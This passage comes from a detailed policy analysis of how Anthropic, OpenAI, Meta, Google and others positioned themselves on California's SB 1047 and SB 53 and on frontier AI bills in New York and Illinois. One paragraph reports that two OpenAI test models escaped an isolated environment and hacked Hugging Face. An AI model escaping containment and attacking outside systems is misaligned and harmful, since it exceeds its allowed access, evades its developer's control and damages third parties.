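| Fine-tuned models to count as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million, with an additional computing threshold | Partly met |
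| No identity checks on large cloud customers | Checks kept | Refused |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports of false statements or breaches of the protocol, and only for direct employees | Protection for reports of any unreasonable risk of critical harm, and for contractors | Refused |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Refused |
| No catch-all category of critical harm | Category kept | Refused |

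Legislators cut enforcement further than Anthropic had asked in one respect. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act against a developer that published no protocol. Under the final text, such a developer could face a court order, but it would owe no set penalty until its failure to publish one caused harm or an imminent threat.

### Two readings of the amendments

*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reported that Wiener called the changes "very reasonable" and believed they met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, but it also noted that California's government would have less power over AI laboratories. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that some experts were upset that legislators had amended the bill at the direction of technology companies.

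The case for the amendments is that they made the bill workable. A state office with no experience building frontier models would have struggled to write good technical rules for them, and bad rules could have discredited safety regulation generally. Developers know their own models best, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

The argument against them is that deterrence works badly for the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. No fine or damages award can undo mass casualties. A disaster could also cost more than a developer is worth, and a company that would go bankrupt anyway has little further reason to fear a lawsuit. On this view, the state most needs its powers before any harm occurs, when a company is deciding whether to release a model that may be unsafe.

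The critics are right that the amendments took an important power from the state, which could no longer fine a developer simply for having a poor protocol. But some enforcement before harm remained. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a release, fine a developer that created an imminent threat, and read the unredacted audit reports.

The amendments also failed to win the industry's support. Anthropic had predicted in July that a narrower bill could attract wider support, but OpenAI announced its opposition within a week of the committee vote, and in August CalMatters (2024) still counted Google and Meta among the opponents.

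### A letter that many took for an endorsement

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The letter, signed by chief executive Dario Amodei, described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted.

Amodei described three benefits of the bill: companies would have to adopt protocols and be honest about them, liability would encourage them to make the protocols effective, and the prospect of both would push them to invest in safety research. He worried that state rules for auditors could bring back rigid standards indirectly, and that the attorney general could use injunctions too broadly. He also listed refused requests for changes to the rules on cloud customers, incident reports and whistleblowers, but thought the burdens of these rules were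 probably manageable.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gave Governor Newsom the pros and cons of the bill to help him decide, but did not ask him to sign it. He also offered general advice on regulation that he hoped would be useful whether or not the bill became law. Anthropic had promised in July to support the bill only if all the amendments it proposed were adopted, and several were not.

Journalists often reported the letter as an endorsement. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) said that the company had announced its support, although it also quoted Amodei's doubts. CalMatters listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters without qualification. But a governor could have accepted everything in the letter and still vetoed the bill in the hope of a better one the next year. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the bill's successor,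 in 2025, it complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the 2024 effort. Anthropic would be unlikely to describe SB 1047 this way if it had fully backed the bill.

Although Anthropic's approval was limited, it supported a rule that would have increased its own legal risk. It proposed that developers share liability for catastrophes that other people caused with their models, and no voluntary commitment had exposed it to that liability. A duty to publish a safety protocol would have added little burden, because Anthropic already had one. In a press release from his office, Senator Scott Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments" that the largest companies had already made.

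### OpenAI's opposition

Also on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them. He wrote that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter, and that states would dilute federal agencies' expertise by competing for the same few specialists. He objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

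Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to who would enforce the protocols. But he did not say that any of the duties were too expensive or technically mistaken, and he proposed no amendments. No change to the text could have satisfied him as long as California was the regulator.

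Kwon offered federal policy as the alternative, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One bill would have given the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, a basis in law. The others would have expanded access to computing resources for research and funded AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have required a developer to write a safety protocol or submit to an audit.

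Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected the company's main argument for a veto, which was about jurisdiction. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and that the state might well have to act alone if Congress did not act.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Musk

Google's registered position was "oppose unless amended", according to an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. This prediction about the state's economy does not identify a clause that Google wanted to change. The Markup reported that opponents as a group mostly attacked the testing requirements and the cost of compliance.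 Google's filing implies that some amendments would have ended its opposition, but the August amendments evidently did not.

Meta registered only "concerns", a milder label that does not commit a company to dropping its objections if the bill changes, but its letter was much more critical. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that in June Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, sent Wiener five pages of "significant concerns". He objected that the bill required developers to meet standards that did not yet exist and placed unrealistic obligations on companies that release open models.

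Liability was central to Sherman's case. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), he argued that Meta would be liable for scenarios it could not prevent, and that companies would therefore stop releasing open models, leaving start-ups with only a handful to choose from. Meta had a commercial interest in the issue, since people had downloaded its open-weight Llama models more than 300 million times.

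The final text addressed part of Meta's complaint. Its definition of a shutdown excluded copies outside the developer's control, and it made a company that spent heavily on fine-tuning someone else's model responsible for the resulting model. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care to keep other copies of its models, including some that outsiders had modified, from enabling a critical harm, even though it could not recall them.

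Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter. A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. OpenAI had the same preference, but Microsoft did not openly oppose the bill as OpenAI did.

Elon Musk personally endorsed the bill in August without asking for amendments, although xAI was building large models that the bill could have covered. His support could be explained by a founder's convictions, but the bill would also have restrained OpenAI, a competitor he had helped found.

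Developers' positions on the bill did not depend on their legal form. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a mission in their charters, yet OpenAI opposed a version of the bill that Anthropic thought was probably worth having. Musk, who ran an ordinary corporation, was the most supportive. A desire to raise rivals' costs does not explain the pattern well either. Anthropic noted in July that OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks much like its own. A law requiring such frameworks should have suited all three if they aimed to burden less prepared competitors, but only Anthropic moved towards supporting it.

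### The employees' statement

On 9 September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk, about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) named three signatories: Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who used to work at Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI; and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal.

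The statement shows that some people with inside knowledge of frontier development disagreed with the companies' official position. It is weaker evidence of a split between managers and their current staff. Hinton and Leike had already left the companies whose opposition to the bill they disputed, and Keele agreed with his employer's founder. Any current employee of Google or OpenAI who signed took more of a risk. But the signatories were self-selected and few compared with the companies' staff, so their views don't show what most staff thought.

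Employees had more visible influence on the bill itself. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google publicly called for stronger whistleblower protections, and an Assembly committee recommended expanding the bill's protections shortly afterwards. Although its charter includes a mission, Anthropic asked legislators in July to narrow those protections because it feared that employees could use them to leak intellectual property or disrupt a company over matters that had little to do with catastrophe.

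### What a public position can show

The four filing labels, and Meta's milder "concerns", are a poor guide to what a company wanted. Anthropic filed in conditional support while asking legislators to delete whole sections of the bill, and Meta filed "concerns" while attacking the bill's central idea. The number of objections is misleading too. Anthropic listed more than a dozen and OpenAI very few, yet Anthropic was much closer to accepting the bill. Companies that hope to live with a law have more reason to object to individual clauses than companies that want no state law at all, which can object to the principle alone.

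The Markup noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote at length about SB 1047 but said little about its whistleblower protections. Their reasons are unclear. They may not have minded the protections, or they may have realized that attacking them would look bad and that a veto of the bill would remove them anyway.

A company's letter also contains the arguments it expects to persuade the reader, which may not be its own reasons. Kwon's letter can't show whether he argued for federal regulation because he sincerely thought states were unsuited to the job or because he expected Congress to do nothing and was content with that.

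Much of the persuasion also happened out of public view. Kwon said Wiener's staff had been talking with OpenAI for several months, and Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Trade associations joined the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) in asking Newsom for a veto, which let member companies benefit from the campaign without signing anything.

The companies' letters on SB 1047 are most useful as a record of what each said it would accept instead. Anthropic said it could support mandatory protocols if they left the details to developers, and OpenAI said it wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. Legislators could later offer each company roughly what it had asked for. If OpenAI then resisted binding federal rules on the same risks, it would seem to have opposed SB 1047 more because it was regulation than because it was a state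 law.

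## Public positions on California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics and policy researchers to lead a group to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. Their June 2025 report favoured published safety plans, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that most of this resembled the vetoed bill, but that the group did not seriously discuss legal liability. Senator Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The new bill dropped most of what developers had attacked in 2024 but kept regulation by the state, which they had also opposed.

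### What the law requires

SB 53's main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes fine-tuning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models had crossed the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though other major laboratories would probably cross it soon.

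Each large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The state sets no standards for these, so each company writes its own and must then follow them. A company can later weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

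The framework covers "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

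When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them. A system card, which many developers already publish to describe a new model's abilities and tests, can serve as this report. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, unless it proposes another reasonable schedule.

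Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's safety controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

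The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. Companies that exceed the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must provide a short factual report about each model, report incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

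The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, such as failing to publish or follow a framework. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, according to *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

### What legislators cut

The bill was stronger in the summer of 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September, lists the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns.

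| Provision | Earlier version | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general could make them by regulation | Department of Technology recommends them; the legislature decides |
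| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Several categories required no actual harm | Some of those now require it |
| False statements about risk | Prohibited | Prohibited unless reasonable and made in good faith |

Dropping the audits probably mattered more than cutting the maximum penalty by $9 million. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but without an auditor the state will mostly learn of violations from the company itself or from an employee willing to report them.

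The final version closely resembles the bill Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports and the exclusion of contractors from whistleblower protection. The committee attributed the 2025 cuts to the bill's opponents, so the resemblance doesn't show that Anthropic asked for them. However, SB 53 leaves out the expensive part of the 2024 proposal, shared liability for catastrophes.

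The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last amendments and four days before the Assembly voted. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous attempt, so the outcome was still in doubt. Anthropic repeated that it would prefer federal rules but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. It also argued that if disclosure stayed voluntary, laboratories with more powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to keep up with rivals.

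Anthropic asked for three further improvements. It warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. The last change would have restored a power similar to the one legislators had just taken from the attorney general. Anthropic did not ask legislators to reinstate the audits or the larger penalty.

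The committee's register lists more than 50 supporters, including trade unions, parents' groups and AI safety organisations. Anthropic is the only frontier developer among them, and no frontier developer is listed as an opponent.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August, four weeks before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements once it had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

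OpenAI would have qualified at once, because it had just announced that it would sign the Code and had already committed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test its models for capabilities relevant to national security. Lehane's request, as worded, required only a signature, and California would not have checked whether the company kept its promises. Californians would also have lost most of the public disclosure that SB 53 requires. Wiener's office noted that European rules have companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 makes companies publish them. Lehane did not suggest that the agreement with CAISI required OpenAI to publish anything or protect whistleblowers.

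Lehane argued that states cannot match the federal government's access to classified information and security experts. He was right, but SB 53 asks companies to describe their own tests, not California to test models. He also warned that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors, who would ignore them, and said the state should exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

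In the letter, Lehane called OpenAI "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity". A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, but OpenAI's capped-profit business would have had to comply with SB 53. Lehane used the mission to argue for fewer duties under state law, while Anthropic, which also has a mission in its charter, supported such duties soon afterward.

Two organisations that track developers' policies disagree about what this letter amounted to. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), by the author of the website AI Lab Watch, states that OpenAI opposed SB 53 and calls the letter "wrong/deceitful". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, records "no public stance" on SB 53 and lists the letter under preemption instead. (Both the Institute and AI Lab Watch had registered in support of the bill, so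 neither had an obvious reason to be kind to OpenAI.)

The Institute is right that OpenAI took no formal position on SB 53. Lehane never named the bill, and he did not ask legislators to reject it or Newsom to veto it. But "no public stance" wrongly suggests that OpenAI was neutral. It publicly asked the governor for an exemption that would have spared it most of the bill's duties. The most accurate entry would be "no position on the bill; sought an exemption from it".

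### Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI

According to a Project Liberty newsletter, Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their views on the bill, and most industry executives stayed neutral. So at least two of the ordinary corporations were invited to comment but took no public position before the vote.

After the legislature passed SB 53, Meta said that the bill had "areas for improvement" but was a step in the right direction. This statement contradicts the Future of Life Institute's table, which also gives Meta "no public stance". Meta's approval might have encouraged Newsom to sign, but it came too late to help the bill pass the Assembly or to protect any clause from amendment.

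Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are not listed in the committee's register. The Institute found no stance from xAI, and only an indirect one from Google, through the trade association TechNet. xAI's silence is a little surprising, because Musk had endorsed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier. He may have lost interest, changed his mind, or thought the new bill too weak to be worth endorsing. No public evidence settles why xAI or Microsoft stayed silent.

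TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took a joint position of "oppose unless amended". Their first complaint was that the bill exempted small companies. They cited DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, as proof that a small developer can build a very capable model. They also called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized. The objection about small companies was reasonable, since Newsom's experts had made the same point, but it was also convenient, because a bill that covered small developers would have united start-ups and large companies against it, as SB 1047 had done.

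| Developer | Before the Assembly vote | Between the vote and the signature | After the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it on 8 September | Still in support | "Proud" to have worked on it |
| OpenAI | Asked on 11 August for an exemption, without naming the bill | Silent | "Pleased" |
| Meta | Silent | A step in the right direction | A positive step |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | Silent | Silent | Silent |

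Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave the company's statement at the signing. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quoted both him and Meta. The Hill reported that Clark praised the law for requiring transparency without dictating technical methods. He also repeated that federal standards were still essential.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was "pleased" that California had created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government. This probably refers to a clause that lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules on incident reporting as a substitute for the state's own, if they are at least as strict. The clause gave OpenAI a small part of what it had asked for in August, but it gives no credit for signing a European code and does not change the duty to publish a framework. Lehane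 was cooler about the new law, saying that America leads best with clear national rules. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes OpenAI and Meta as offering "soft support", which seems fair, though the support came after the vote.

### David Sacks's accusation

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Clark described his fear of where AI was heading. He said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had also complained that SB 53 put start-ups at a disadvantage.

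Dario Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company. Much of his statement listed areas where Anthropic and the Trump administration agreed.

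Amodei answers the claim about start-ups well. The exemption still leaves lighter duties on a small company that trains a model above the computing threshold, but hardly any start-up was in that position in 2025. The trade associations, whose members include Anthropic's largest competitors, objected to sparing small developers, and Anthropic would have had reason to join them if it had wanted to use the law to keep newcomers out.

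Sacks also overstated Anthropic's role. Three nonprofits sponsored SB 53, Newsom's experts supplied its main ideas, and Anthropic endorsed it in the last week of the session. But Clark said that Anthropic had worked with Wiener on the bill. Its influence was therefore probably larger than the late endorsement suggests, though the public record doesn't show by how much.

A narrower version of the charge is that Anthropic wanted to burden its large rivals with practices it had already adopted. The exemption is not evidence against this, but the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals because, as with SB 1047, they already had similar frameworks.

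### What the endorsement cost Anthropic

Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which serves as the safety framework the bill requires, and its system cards, which can serve as transparency reports. It named no existing practice that matched the duties to report incidents and send confidential risk summaries to the state. Those duties are new work, but they add little burden for a company with thousands of customers and a large safety staff.

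The law did limit Anthropic's freedom. Before 2026, Anthropic could break its own policy and suffer only embarrassment, or stop publishing it. Now it must keep a framework, follow it, and publicly explain any change. A company that expected competition to put pressure on its policy might want such a legal obligation, especially if its rivals had the same one. However, Anthropic still writes its own framework, and $1 million is a small fine for a developer that would gain a lot by releasing a model early.

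So the endorsement is weak evidence that Anthropic would make a real sacrifice for its mission. Its 2024 proposal on liability was better evidence, because a court could have ordered damages far above SB 53's penalties. AI Lab Watch argues that Anthropic basically opposes any regulation beyond transparency. That overstates the company's position in 2024, when it proposed liability, but fits what it asked for in 2025.

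Supporting SB 53 probably hurt Anthropic more politically than legally. Anthropic backed the bill while other developers stayed quiet or asked for exemptions, and five weeks later Sacks, a senior White House adviser, was attacking the company by name. He was reacting to Clark's essay and Anthropic's wider record on state regulation as well as to SB 53. It is unclear how much of this Anthropic expected.

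OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain by the cost of compliance. It also had a published framework and system cards, so complying would have required little extra work, yet it tried to avoid complying. This fits its earlier opposition to SB 1047, when it objected mainly to California's role as the regulator.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

A year later, on 21 August 2026, OpenAI reversed its position and asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. SB 53 did not require it to, because losing control of a model is a reportable incident under the law only if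 someone is injured or killed. The September 2025 amendments had narrowed several categories of incident in this way, which was a victory for the industry and may be why the law did not cover the attack.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. These proposals are much more demanding than a duty to publish a plan. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had publicly said its own new safeguards required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

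Sacks's accusation against Anthropic now fit OpenAI at least as well. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposals could create a "moat" around established developers if the rules eventually reached smaller ones. OpenAI had already paid for much of the work, and a law would make its competitors pay for it too. Kimura saw no contradiction in also thinking that the protections might be needed.

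By this time OpenAI had become a public benefit corporation whose directors had to put the mission first on safety matters. That might have contributed to its change of position, but the attack on Hugging Face is a more obvious cause, and outsiders cannot separate the two. OpenAI also described itself as a supporter of SB 53. The nonprofit Encode had sponsored the bill and received a subpoena from OpenAI in 2025. Encode's Nathan Calvin found this self-description "a little funny" given how the company had behaved at the time. He still welcomed the request, because many policymakers had not yet grasped that a model can be dangerous before its release. California's legislative session had only days left, and OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the law did not change.

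## Public positions on other state bills, 2025 to 2026

In the year after Newsom signed SB 53, New York and Illinois enacted frontier safety laws, and California added two laws on outside checks of AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI eventually supported all four. They publicly disagreed over another Illinois bill, which would have protected developers from lawsuits after a catastrophe.

### New York's RAISE Act

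New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version required large developers to write and publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), legislators had also passed an audit requirement similar to the one Illinois later adopted.

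Anthropic's Jack Clark criticised the bill on X that month, though he said the company had no official position. He objected to its broad definitions, its short deadline for reporting incidents, and the prospect of large fines for minor violations, which he thought could endanger smaller companies. Most of this repeated what Anthropic had said about SB 1047 a year earlier. The point about smaller companies was weak, because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, replied that he had designed it to exclude small companies.

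The bill did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53. The final agreement used that law as its base, with a few stricter changes. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the bill on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would amend it in the new year. Eight days earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026).

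The agreed law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It kept the 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's 15 days, and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. But it dropped the audits and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Gounardes still called it the strongest AI safety law in the country.

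*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the bill when Hochul signed it, while calling for federal legislation. By then the bill mostly repeated duties they already had in California, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed it because of this overlap. Anthropic's support is compatible with Clark's criticism in June, since the agreed text dropped much of what he had criticized, although it kept the short deadline.

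OpenAI seems to have had a hand in the rewriting. Encode's Nathan Calvin said the company weakened the New York bill largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI, but the company's own Chris Lehane gave a similar account in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). He said that he and his colleagues had been particularly successful in shaping both states' laws through the governors. (A super PAC partly funded by OpenAI's president, meanwhile, was spending heavily to keep Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, out of Congress.)

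### A liability shield in Illinois

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, filed SB 3444. The bill would have exempted frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion.

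Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a test, and its model then helped someone make a biological weapon that injured 200 people. Victims can ordinarily win a negligence case by proving that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injuries. SB 3444 would have required them to prove that the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it, or meant to cause harm. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the law does not usually require such proof for highly dangerous activities, and often imposes liability for them regardless of fault.

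A developer could also have qualified for the shield without following the bill's own rules for protocols and reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), it would have counted as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Lehane had asked Newsom for almost the same arrangement in August 2025, but the Illinois version would also have protected developers from victims' lawsuits.

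OpenAI testified in favour of Illinois SB 3444, which Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, described as "an initiative of OpenAI". A company spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A limit on liability can be a fair exchange for demanding safety duties, but SB 3444 required documents of a kind that OpenAI already published, so the company would have given up very little. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators write stricter liability bills, called the exchange "pretty indefensible".

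Anthropic announced its opposition in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Munis that a transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was consistent with the company's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which proposed that developers share liability for catastrophes. The shield would have protected Anthropic as much as OpenAI, but Anthropic gave up less by opposing it than it might have, because experts already thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

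Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, a bill by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. It would have required frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and chatbot companies with at least $25 million, to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. Frontier developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Munis reported that the bill would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic had less commercial reason than OpenAI to object to this liability, because its terms require Claude users to be adults, while OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

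OpenAI then changed its position in the second week of May, when Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). This is hard to reconcile with its earlier testimony, because the safe harbor was the bill's main effect. SB 3444 never came to a vote, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills.

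Pressure from OpenAI's staff may have contributed to the change. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, employees complained to the global affairs team about the company's policy work and confronted Lehane at a tense meeting in May, though the account of the meeting comes from one unnamed employee. Outside criticism was also severe, so staff pressure was probably one of several causes.

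OpenAI supported the liability shield bill even though its directors were already required to put the mission first on safety and security issues. The bill would have made victims' legal claims after a catastrophe much weaker. The directors may have thought the bill served the mission, or they may not have been consulted.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

The week OpenAI disavowed the shield, it endorsed SB 315, another of Edly-Allen's bills. Like the California and New York laws, SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the definitions and enforcement provisions of the three laws nearly identical. Illinois added the outside audit that legislators in California and New York had dropped.

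From 1 January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies. The law sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, send those employees monthly updates, and summarise the concerns for directors every quarter. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

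The audits reduce reliance on self-reporting, a weakness of SB 53. But the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's AI accountability lab, told Capitol News Illinois that many of the requirements were modest relative to the technology and should be a foundation for accountability rather than its limit.

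Both companies supported SB 315 before its passage was certain. The trade association TechNet objected to it in committee on 20 May, and Transformer reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both this bill and the RAISE Act. The NYU Stern Center describes a "fierce tech lobby" against SB 315 that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. The House passed the bill 110 to 0, and five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

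On SB 315, the two developers with a mission in their charters took a different position from the industry's trade groups, roughly as one would expect if such a mission mattered. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the opposition came from trade groups, so it is hard to say where Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon individually stood. OpenAI had also supported the shield a month earlier under the same charter.

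Calvin told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised, because he had expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits. He thought the company's earlier state lobbying had been "reactive and haphazard", and that its work in Illinois looked like a deliberate change of approach.

Anthropic had also changed its position, having been wary of state rules for auditors in 2024. An audit against a company's own framework fits more easily with Anthropic's long-standing view that developers should decide what their safety plans contain. But annual audits were a new legal duty, and Anthropic's support for them is stronger evidence that it would accept a burden than its endorsement of SB 53 was. Fernandez welcomed the bill as "enforceable accountability", according to The X Radio.

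### California's verifiers and auditors

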